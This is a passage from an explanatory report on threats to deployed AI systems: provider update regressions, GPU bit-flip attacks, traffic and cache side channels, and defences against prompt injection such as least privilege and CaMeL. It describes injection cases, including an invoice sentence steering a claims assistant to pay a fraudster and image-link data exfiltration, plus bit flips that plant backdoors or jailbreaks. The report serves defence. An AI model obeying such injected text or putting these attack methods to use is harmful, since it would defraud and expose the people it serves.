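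User complaints led Anthropic to the faults, though slowly. The first arrived in early August and looked like the usual variation in feedback. As complaints increased, the company opened an investigation late in the month, but privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three overlapping faults produced different symptoms that did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

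### Three product changes at Anthropic

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026. This time the changes were in Claude Code and two related products, and the model and the API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff and told users about the change in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

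A change to Claude Code on 26 March introduced a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it when choosing its next steps. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools.

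The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. When they later had two Claude models review the faulty code and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

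The last change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt. Anthropic's newest model tended to write too much, so the company told it to keep text between tool requests to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance from the instruction, and they withdrew it on 20 April.

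None of the three changes would have affected an insurer whose connecting program called the API directly. But an insurer that had built the claims assistant with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, might have been affected, because the SDK was one of the products involved. Anthropic did not trace the complaints to altered weights in either account, so a check that compared the weights with a trusted copy would have found nothing wrong in either period.

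### Comparison with a software library

Chishti and Oyinloye treat model updates as a software supply chain problem, in which a product depends on parts that other people maintain. The insurer's connecting program has many such parts, including a library that extracts text from invoices. When a new version of the library comes out, the insurer can keep the old one, compare the two line by line if the source code is available, and install the new one after its tests pass. If payments then go wrong, a programmer can restore the old version that afternoon and see whether the problem disappears.

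A hosted model usually allows none of this. The insurer has no copy of the weights or the serving software, and the provider decides when to retire a version. Selecting a fixed snapshot helps, but the servers and software that run it may still change, as Anthropic's routing fault showed. Some of these limits are the provider's choice. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, one of the seven hosts, keeps old versions available and identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A customer who recorded the hash during testing could later check whether the same version was still in use.

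Conventional online services also change without their customers' consent. A postcode lookup service can replace all its software overnight, but its answers have a documented format and a customer can check them against known addresses. The claims assistant could keep to its format and still become more likely to pay doubtful claims.

An insurer that chose to keep an old model to avoid regressions would also keep that model's weaker resistance to prompt injection. Maintainers of a conventional software library can often issue a small security patch that leaves everything else alone. Further training changes weights that the model uses for all its work, so the insurer can't get the better resistance to injection without the other changes.

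## How do physical tampering and memory faults affect AI systems?

A provider changes a model's weights on purpose when it updates the model. Someone with access to the hardware, or a fault in a memory chip, can change them without the provider's knowledge. The insurer's program code and the incoming claims may then be the same as before, but the machine calculates with the wrong weights.

### What a person with access can do

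An attacker can alter a system by swapping one of its parts, such as a memory module or a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The swap can happen before delivery, during a repair or in the server room. An attacker can also steal secrets without changing any parts, by reading the data that passes between them.

*YAVIN* (2026), a design for more secure memory, names bus probing, cold-boot extraction and active tampering as threats to data that has left the processor. Bus probing records the signals on the connections between the processor and memory. Cold-boot extraction relies on memory chips keeping their contents briefly after losing power. Active tampering changes the data instead of copying it.

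The fraud model's weights are stored in a file on the insurer's disk and, while the model runs, in the server's memory. Encrypting the disk would protect them from a thief who stole it, but the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. A fraud ring with a copy of the model could score its false claims privately and adjust them until they passed. The theft would breach confidentiality without changing the model's scores, so the insurer couldn't detect it by monitoring the model.

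### Attacks on trusted execution hardware

Some processors can protect a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes as a hardware-enforced isolation boundary. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so even someone who controls the operating system can't read it. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. On recent Nvidia GPUs, the protection covers model weights, prompts and generated tokens. An insurer that rented a server for its fraud model could use these features to hide the weights from the hosting company.

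In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published *TEE.fail*, an attack on this hardware. According to SecurityWeek, it requires physical access to the server and an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the new device cost less than $1,000 to build from ordinary electronic parts.

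The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can see when a value recurs without being able to decrypt it. The researchers used such patterns to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that sign attestations on some fully updated machines. Someone with a stolen signing key can vouch for a machine that has no protection. The researchers ran AI workloads outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's checks. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations.

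*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists two other attacks, *BadRAM* (2025) and *Battering RAM* (2026), that use memory aliasing. In memory aliasing, two addresses lead to the same memory cells, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. AMD processors can check for aliases at startup, but *Battering RAM* used a cheap interposer to evade the check, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). That paper's own attack used only software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors, which derive their attestation keys from that secret.

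A fraudster who can only send emails can't open a server in a data centre, but the hosting company's technicians can. The insurer would be paying for trusted execution so that it didn't have to trust those technicians. Designs that build on this hardware may not address physical tampering. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for attesting to the properties of generative models, treats memory interposers and swapped GPUs as out of scope.

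### From electrical disturbance to a wrong weight

Memory-fault attacks can change a model without anyone touching the machine. DRAM, the main type of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program reads the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row may lose or gain enough charge to flip its bit. The usual access permissions do not stop this effect, called Rowhammer, because the program never accesses the neighbouring row.

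The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the weight is

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14 and f is 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first digit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Other flips in the same weight do much less:

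| Bit that flips | New value of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes almost all the weights in a typical model. Flipping that bit to 1 generally multiplies the weight by 65,536, and the result can far outweigh the rest of the network's contribution to the answer.

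Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. The University of Toronto team induced eight bit flips across four banks, or sections, of its memory, with error correction switched off. They used four of the flips, one at a time, against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Each flip struck the same physical cell every time, so they moved the model in memory up to 50 times to change which weight the flip hit, and reported the worst result.

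Two of the four flips landed on the top exponent bit. In the worst cases, one of these flips cut the ResNet50 model's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent, about what random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would achieve. The other two flips landed in the fraction and made almost no difference. On average across the five models, eight placements were enough to remove over 99 per cent of the original accuracy.

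A fraud model damaged this badly might give every claim the same score, which staff would probably notice within a day. Subtler changes would be more useful to a criminal. In their later paper on GPUThor, the Toronto researchers cite work on planting a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen signal, with a single bit flip, and on jailbreaking a language model with at most 25. These attacks have to hit particular bits, whereas the accuracy attack could use any of many weights.

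### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware find and reverse a flip. The principle fits into a block of eight bits. Bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data. When writing them, the hardware sets bits 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

- Check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
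- Check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

It then sets bit 8 so that the whole block contains an even number of ones. When it reads the block, it repeats all four counts. If one of the first seven bits has flipped, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position.

| Bits that flipped | Failed checks | Ones in whole block | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4, total 6 | Odd | Flips bit 6 back |
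| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4, total 6 | Even | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 and 4, total 7 | Odd | Flips bit 7, so four bits are now wrong |

With two flips, the failed checks point to bit 6, which did not flip. A single flip would have made the total number of ones odd, so the even total shows that more than one bit flipped. Three flips make the total odd again and look the same as a single flip in bit 7. The hardware then "corrects" bit 7 and passes on the damaged data as sound.

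ECC protects well against random faults, because two independent flips will rarely hit the same small block before the hardware corrects the first. It also stopped GPUHammer, which produced only isolated flips. Nvidia recommended switching ECC on, although Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 per cent in machine-learning programs on the A6000, and the check bits take up about 6 per cent of the memory. The protection relies on errors being independent, which is no longer true when an attacker can cause many flips close together.

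### GPUThor and error correction

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported a much stronger attack in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, compared with about 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer on the A6000. The flips were dense enough for several to fall within the same 16 bytes, which the researchers infer share one byte of check bits. They counted 387 double flips and two triple flips within such blocks.

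Those counts were made with ECC off, so they show what it would have faced. The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud company that supplied the other three GPUs did not let customers switch it on. With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it corrected wrongly. The GPU counted the triple flip as a correctable error, so an administrator reading the error log would have thought the correction had worked.

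The detected errors also caused harm, because each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. They occurred about once an hour, so if every recovery took about 20 minutes, the card would be out of service for more than five hours a day. After 18 hours, one memory bank had accumulated enough errors for the card to qualify as defective under Nvidia's replacement policy.

Programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after a detected error and could still use the corrupted data. For 26 of the 94 errors, that was long enough for an ordinary program to take full control of the host computer if the computer's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The silently miscorrected error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

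The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that these takeovers worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates them only on the A6000. The paper also doesn't report tampering with an AI model, though someone with full control of the insurer's server could replace the fraud model's weights instead of flipping their bits one at a time.

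Nvidia's August 2026 guidance, as summarised by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, advises administrators to combine ECC with IOMMU protection rather than rely on ECC alone, and to watch for unexpected resets and rising error counts. A driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors, one of the main warning signs, becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so it could fail to reveal an attack.

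### Hardware and sharing arrangements not covered

Experiments have produced bit flips on four related workstation cards, all with GDDR6 memory. The GPUThor attack produced none on Nvidia's A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or A30, among others, and GPUHammer produced none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an A100. Other chips may resist bit flips, or they may need an attack that nobody has found yet. The experiments do not show that a stranger can corrupt a large hosted model, because providers usually run such models on data-centre chips with high-bandwidth memory, like the A100 and its successors.

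The newer H100 and RTX 5090 GPUs have error correction inside their memory chips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues expect this to hide single bit flips but think multiple flips might still get past it. They did not demonstrate an attack on either card.

The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU. In the GPUHammer experiments, the attacker's program and the victim's model took turns on the same card, with their data in the same memory bank. Nvidia offers two features that should prevent this. One divides a card's memory into separate partitions, and the other, confidential computing, gives a whole GPU to one customer. The researchers left attacks on both for future work.

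The insurer's server runs only the insurer's programs, so no other customer could hammer its memory. A fraudster would first have to get code onto the machine, perhaps in a malicious model file. That code might already be able to read or replace the fraud model, so GPUThor would help the fraudster mainly if the insurer had confined the code to an account with few permissions.

### Processors that compute wrong results

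Hardware can also corrupt a calculation without an attacker. A processor with a manufacturing defect or worn parts may get certain operations wrong while everything else works. Engineers call this silent data corruption when no error message or crash follows. ECC doesn't catch these errors, because the memory receives the wrong answer from the processor and stores it with matching check bits.

Engineers at Meta described an example in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Some files were disappearing from a database after decompression. The engineers traced the problem to one core of one processor, which calculated 1.1⁵² correctly but gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The program used that result as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it.

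Faulty processors are uncommon, but large companies own enough machines to encounter them regularly. *Cores that don't count* (2021), a paper by Google engineers, reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. At a rate of roughly one affected machine in a thousand, a provider with 100,000 machines would have about 100 affected machines, while an insurer with a single server would probably never have one.

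Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training the company's largest model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, or one every nine days, although that includes only corruption that somebody noticed. All three reports describe earlier generations of hardware, so the rates may be different on current chips.

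Silent corruption is the closest hardware counterpart to drift. Both can make a system less accurate after testing, without an intruder or an alarm. If a worn processor began to score some theft claims too low, the insurer would miss more fraud, just as it would if criminals had changed their methods. Running the same claims on another server can distinguish the two, because a drifted fraud model gives the same outdated scores on every working server, while a faulty processor gives different scores from the others.

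The comparison is harder for the claims assistant because its answers vary between runs even on fault-free hardware. The provider would have to compare many answers or check the underlying calculations directly.

### Comparison with prompt injection and drift

| Question | Physical tampering or memory-fault attack | Faulty processor | Prompt injection | Model drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker | A defect or wear | An attacker | A changing world or a provider's update |
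| Access | The hardware, or a program running on it | None | Any text the model will read | None |
| Harm | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Mainly reliability | Mainly confidentiality or integrity | Mainly reliability |
| Reproduction | A weak memory cell may flip again in the same place | Often possible, but only on the faulty machine | The same text may succeed once and fail the next time | Old inputs give stable scores, unless a provider changed the model |
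| Detection | Inspection, error counts or comparison with a trusted copy | Comparison with another machine | Examination of the text and the actions that followed | Correct answers for recent cases, or repeated tests |
| Repair | Reload the weights and replace or isolate the weak part | Replace the processor | No complete repair within the model | Retrain, or ask the provider to reverse the update |

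Tampering that alters a system changes the stored model or its computation, whereas prompt injection leaves both intact. Replacing every chip in the provider's data centre would therefore not protect the insurer from the instructions injected into the windscreen invoice.

Rowhammer flips bits in the working copy of the weights in GPU memory but leaves the trusted file on disk intact. An investigator who checked that file would therefore find nothing wrong. Reloading it would remove the damage, at least until the cell flipped again.

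A corrupted weight can affect every claim the fraud model scores until somebody reloads the model, whereas an invoice containing a prompt injection usually affects only the claim it arrives with. But a fraudster who wants one payment would find it much easier to email an invoice than to use the published GPU attacks, which require running code on a particular kind of card.

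## What do side channels reveal about AI systems?

The time a computation takes, the power it uses and the length of the messages it produces can all depend on data that the system should keep secret. An attacker who wants information rather than a payment may be able to infer that data from these measurements, without running code on the insurer's machines or sending its assistant an email.

### A comparison that stops early

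Suppose the insurer's website asks garages for a four-character access code. The program compares each guess with the right code, K7QX, one character at a time, and stops at the first wrong character to save work:

| Guess | Characters compared before stopping |
|---|---|
| AAAA | 1 |
| KAAA | 2 |
| K7AA | 3 |
| K7QA | 4 |

The program runs longer when more of the guess is correct. An attacker can try all 36 letters and digits in the first position, keep the one with the longest response time, and move on to the second. Finding all four characters this way takes at most 4 × 36 = 144 guesses, compared with up to 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, without the timing. Each extra comparison lasts only billionths of a second, so an attacker on a network would have to repeat every guess many times and average the response times.

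Paul Kocher started the study of timing attacks in 1996, when he showed that the time a computer spends on cryptographic calculations can reveal its secret keys. The classic fix is constant-time code. For example, a constant-time routine that checks a four-character guess compares all four characters, records any mismatch and returns a result only at the end, so its running time doesn't depend on how much of the guess was right.

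Constant-time code requires three extra comparisons here, but applying the same rule to a language model would add a lot of overhead because the provider would have to make every answer as long and as slow as the longest one.

### What encryption leaves visible

Many services stream a model's answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of each piece but not its size, because the encrypted version is longer than the original by a constant amount.

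Suppose the claims assistant's provider streams one token per packet, with 100 bytes of fixed overhead. In the last column, the provider also adds 0 to 20 random characters to each packet, a defence called padding.

| Text in the packet | Length, including any space before the word | Packet size | Size with random padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 4 | 104 | 117 |
| claim | 6 | 106 | 109 |
| was | 4 | 104 | 121 |
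| refused | 8 | 108 | 112 |

An eavesdropper sees only the packet sizes and arrival times. If the last word were "approved", the last packet would be 109 bytes long instead of 108, so an eavesdropper who knew the insurer's standard wording could tell a refusal from an approval. One who didn't know the wording could still use the lengths to narrow down the possibilities. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used a language model to guess whole sentences from a sequence of token lengths.

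With padding, a final packet of 112 bytes could contain either word. But the eavesdropper can still count the packets, and the random variations in padding partly cancel out over a long answer. In an answer of 400 tokens and 2,000 characters, the total padding would usually be within about 120 characters of its average of 4,000. An eavesdropper who subtracted that average would usually know the length of the text to within about 6 per cent.

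The timing of a model's output can also leak information. Some providers speed up a model with speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the model checks them together. Predictable text then arrives faster than surprising text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reproduces the abstracts of two papers on attacks that exploit this difference. Carlini and Nasr could tell medical conversations from programming ones with over 90 per cent precision on open-source systems, and could distinguish between specific messages on ChatGPT and Claude. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* identified which of 50 prompts a user had sent in 24 to 99.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. It did so even when the output was highly random.

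### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, the broadest test of commercial services, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise conversations on one topic from the encrypted traffic of 28 models. They assumed an observer who can record the traffic but cannot decrypt or change it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

The topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each version to every model 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and inserted random extra spaces so no two requests were identical. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, holding back 20 of the 100 versions to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

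Each classifier's score is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent and guessing scores about 50. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. Its lowest score was 71.2 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

These scores come from a test in which almost half the conversations were about money laundering. In real traffic the topic would be rare, so the researchers also projected the precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations to each one on the topic. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

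precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

For 17 models, projected precision was 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall. Microsoft said such results meant that an eavesdropper would catch some of the target conversations with no false alarms, but cautioned that the figures were projections from limited data.

For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision fell from 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall to 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. The formula gives the lower figure for a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions, a fifth of the Quora set. Even a classifier with no false alarms in a test of that size could have a true false-alarm rate of about one in 800. It would then flag 12 or 13 unrelated conversations for each on-topic conversation in the traffic, and its precision at 20 per cent recall would be under 2 per cent. The study shows convincingly that topics leak, but it was too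 small to establish that anyone could reliably pick out one conversation in 10,000.

An eavesdropper on the insurer's connection would have an easier task, because the common types of claim come up more often. Suppose 40 of every 100 claims are for theft, and a classifier flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 32 theft claims and three others, a precision of 91 per cent. However, all the traffic comes from the insurer's server, so the eavesdropper would still have to work out which customer made each claim.

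### Padding, batching and added traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was both very vulnerable and unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batching, with five tokens in each packet | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent steps |
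| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers measured padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. In the simulations, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models. But Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Plus already sent about 4.4 tokens per packet, and the classifiers still scored 99.1 per cent on it.

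The difference between scores of 92.9 and 97.5 per cent is large when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifiers scored 93.4 per cent on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, but their projected precision was only 2.3 per cent at a recall of 10 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably removed the practical risk from current techniques, though better ones might restore it.

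By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences. Some other providers declined to do so, and several never replied. According to the documentation for OpenAI's programming library, streamed answers include random padding by default, and customers who trust their network can switch it off to save bandwidth.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *NetEcho*, finding full defences in only one of seven common ways of building an application on a language model. Using other language models, they recovered on average about 70 per cent of the information in medical and legal conversations. They also wrote that OpenAI left its API traffic unpadded, which conflicts with OpenAI's documentation. They may have collected their data before the fix, which McDonald and Bar Or date to August 2025.

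Later work suggests that the problem extends to agents. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, a classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and the prompt's category, from six options, with 76.7 per cent. For groups of agents working together, it identified the type of task, from ten options, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy. But the researchers ran open-weight models on their own server, so these figures don't measure how well commercial providers' padding works. The classifier also chose only from a fixed list, whereas real traffic would include models and tasks that it had never seen.

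The insurer can easily reduce the leak by having the connecting program request the complete answer instead of a stream, since nobody watches the assistant's text appear. Microsoft suggests this for users worried about privacy. An eavesdropper would then see only the total size and the waiting time, which can still hint at the decision if, for example, refusals need longer explanations than approvals.

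### Shared caches

A second channel comes from reusing work between requests. A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first token. Many providers cache the intermediate results, and if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses them and the first token arrives sooner.

If two customers share a cache, one can use it to test guesses about the other's prompts. An attacker who knew the insurer's system prompt could send it followed by the beginning of a possible email. A fast response would suggest that the assistant had recently processed an email starting that way. The attacker could then extend the guess, as with the access code. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes attacks that recover a secret one token or short phrase at a time.

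The method is harder in practice than with the access code. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, point out that a probe also enters the cache, so a second attempt at the same guess will be fast whether or not the guess was right. The attacker therefore can't simply repeat a guess and average the times.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024, comparing response times for prompts that should have been in the cache with times for random ones. The researchers detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, including OpenAI, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers disclosed the results.

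Providers now generally limit cache sharing to a single account, according to Sun and Xiao. Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching* says that different organisations never share a cache and that most of its platforms also separate workspaces within an organisation. These limits protect the insurer from strangers, but not from someone who has stolen its access key or from another program that uses the same account. In Sun and Xiao's laboratory test, an attacker inside the victim's account picked the right prompt out of eight in 28 per cent of trials, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

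Isolating every request would close this gap, but the servers would have to repeat work. Yan and Zhang found that isolation raised the typical wait for the first token by roughly 45 per cent on a model with 14 billion weights. They and Sun and Xiao instead propose keeping the shared cache and delaying answers, so that a reused prompt seems to take as long as a new one. This resembles constant-time code, except that the server can process other requests during the delay. Sun and Xiao's system delays every such answer and kept about 98 per cent of the throughput of unprotected sharing. Yan and Zhang's system starts the delays only after somebody has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text, so the first few guesses remain unprotected. Each team tested its own design, and neither reports that a commercial provider uses it.

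### Power and electromagnetic measurements

Side channels can also reveal the model itself. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker who knows the inputs can record these signals while the chip multiplies them by an unknown weight, calculate the signals each possible weight would produce, and keep the closest match. This requires a probe on the power supply or very close to the chip, and the published recoveries that Vassilev and colleagues cite involved simple networks. A hosted model with billions of weights, spread over many chips that serve several customers at once, would be far harder to attack. Timing can reveal part of a model's structure without physical access. Gu and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models, which converts text into lists of numbers for searching, could reuse its work on the shared beginning of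 two texts even when their endings differed. This is possible only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones, a detail that OpenAI had not published.

### Observing a model and influencing it

An eavesdropper who records the claims assistant's traffic doesn't affect its behavior, so the assistant still pays the right garage and the insurer's logs contain no trace of the attack. Prompt injection, by contrast, works only if it changes the model's output. For example, an email containing injected instructions might make the assistant include another customer's medical details in its reply. Because the email tool has permission to send replies, the details would leave through a permitted output, and the attacker could read them directly.

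Padding would not prevent this, because it hides a message's size from outsiders but leaves the text intact for the recipient. Making a model ignore every injected instruction would not stop the eavesdropper, because the questions in the Whisper Leak experiment contained no attack and the models answered them normally. Blocking outbound data after an injection would not change what the eavesdropper sees either, since the assistant still has to exchange packets with its provider.

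Some timing attacks do involve sending inputs. A cache probe, for example, is a request, so the provider can look for suspicious patterns of requests, but the probe doesn't alter anyone else's answers. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes timing leaks as the mirror image of attacks that overload a service with inputs chosen to take a long time. Both exploit differences in how much computation inputs need, but overload attacks harm availability, while timing leaks harm confidentiality.

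The two threats can also combine. Sun and Xiao warn that injected instructions could make an agent probe the cache from its owner's account and send the results to the attacker. Resisting the injection would stop that attack, but a thief with the insurer's access key could send the same probes without involving the assistant.

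## Which defences against software exploits also limit prompt injection?

Some defences against software exploits could have stopped the payment in the windscreen fraud, unlike padding and separate caches, which protect the claims assistant from eavesdroppers. The defences that work best against prompt injection limit what each part of a system can do, because the engineers who designed them assumed that an intruder would eventually control one of those parts. Defences that depend on recognising an attack, or on correcting one particular mistake, work badly against prompt injection.

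### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. A company's web server might run under an account that can read the website's files but not the payroll. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the server can't read the payroll either.

The insurer can narrow the claims assistant's tools in the same way. The connecting program can identify the policy from the sender's registered address and let the lookup return only that record. It can restrict the email tool to addresses on file and refuse any payment above £500. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so no wording in an email can change them, and an injected request for another customer's medical letter would fail.

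But the assistant has to keep the permissions its job requires, and an attacker can use those. The windscreen fraud required only one payment of an ordinary size. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same problem for a booking assistant that has no more access than its user. It can't show the user a colleague's calendar, but an injection in a hotel's description can still make it misuse the user's own access.

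### Sandboxes and outbound connections

A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. Browsers run web pages in sandboxes so that a page that exploits a flaw in the browser can't easily read the user's files. The insurer should open attachments in one, because a malicious file might exploit the library that extracts the text. The sandbox would not stop the sentence in the windscreen invoice, because the library would extract it with the rest of the text.

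Sandboxes matter more for agents that write and run their own code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that answers questions from a company's databases by writing small analysis programs. If those programs run in an environment with only the connections they need, an injection can't make them damage other systems or send data to an outside server. It could still make the agent reveal data in the charts and answers it is supposed to produce.

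Restrictions on outbound connections limit where a compromised program can send data. They help against a known attack in which an injected prompt makes a model put private data in the web address of an image. When the victim's software tries to load the image, it sends the address, including the data, to the attacker's server. The insurer could remove images and links from the assistant's replies and let the connecting program contact only the model provider and the insurer's own systems. However, a fraudster who holds a policy is also a customer, so the email tool would still deliver whatever the assistant wrote to him.

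### Privileges that depend on the author

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The insurer wouldn't let a stranger operate its payment tool, so it shouldn't let a model that has read the stranger's email operate it either.

| Author of the text | What the author may do | What the assistant may do after reading it |
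|---|---|---|
| The insurer | Use every tool | Use every tool |
| A customer | See their own policy and submit a claim | Look up that policy and record the claim |
| A garage | Submit an invoice | Record the invoice |

If the assistant reads text from several people, it should keep only the privileges they all share. A garage has no right to see a customer's policy, so the assistant should look up the policy before it opens the garage's invoice, and lose access to it afterwards. The connecting program can't safely restore the assistant's privileges while the invoice remains in the context, because the invoice can affect every later token, so it has to start a new context for the next claim.

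Computer security has used a similar rule since the 1970s. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares modern defences for agents with the integrity model that Biba published in 1977. In one version of that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and can then no longer alter anything at a higher level.

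If applied strictly, the rule would stop the claims assistant from paying anyone, because every claim arrives in an outsider's email. The insurer needs a way to pass a few facts, such as the cost of a repair, from the email to the payment tool without letting the rest of the email control what the assistant does.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control is one defence against software exploits that also limits prompt injection. It labels data by source or secrecy and enforces rules on where that data may go. A conventional program might label a password as secret, give the same label to anything it calculates from the password, and refuse to write anything with that label to a public log.

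Labels are hard to use with a language model because, once the assistant has read an untrusted invoice, a cautious system has to label everything the assistant writes as untrusted.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

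The two-model design stops an injection from choosing the tools, but the quarantined model may still return the wrong data. If the privileged model asks for the garage's account number, an injected sentence can make the quarantined model return the fraudster's. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and presented CaMeL, a system that adds labels to this design.

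### How CaMeL works

CaMeL assumes that the initial request is trustworthy. For a personal assistant, that request comes from the user. The insurer's customers are outsiders, so the request would have to come from the insurer, as a standing instruction to process each windscreen claim and pay the garage if the policy covers the damage.

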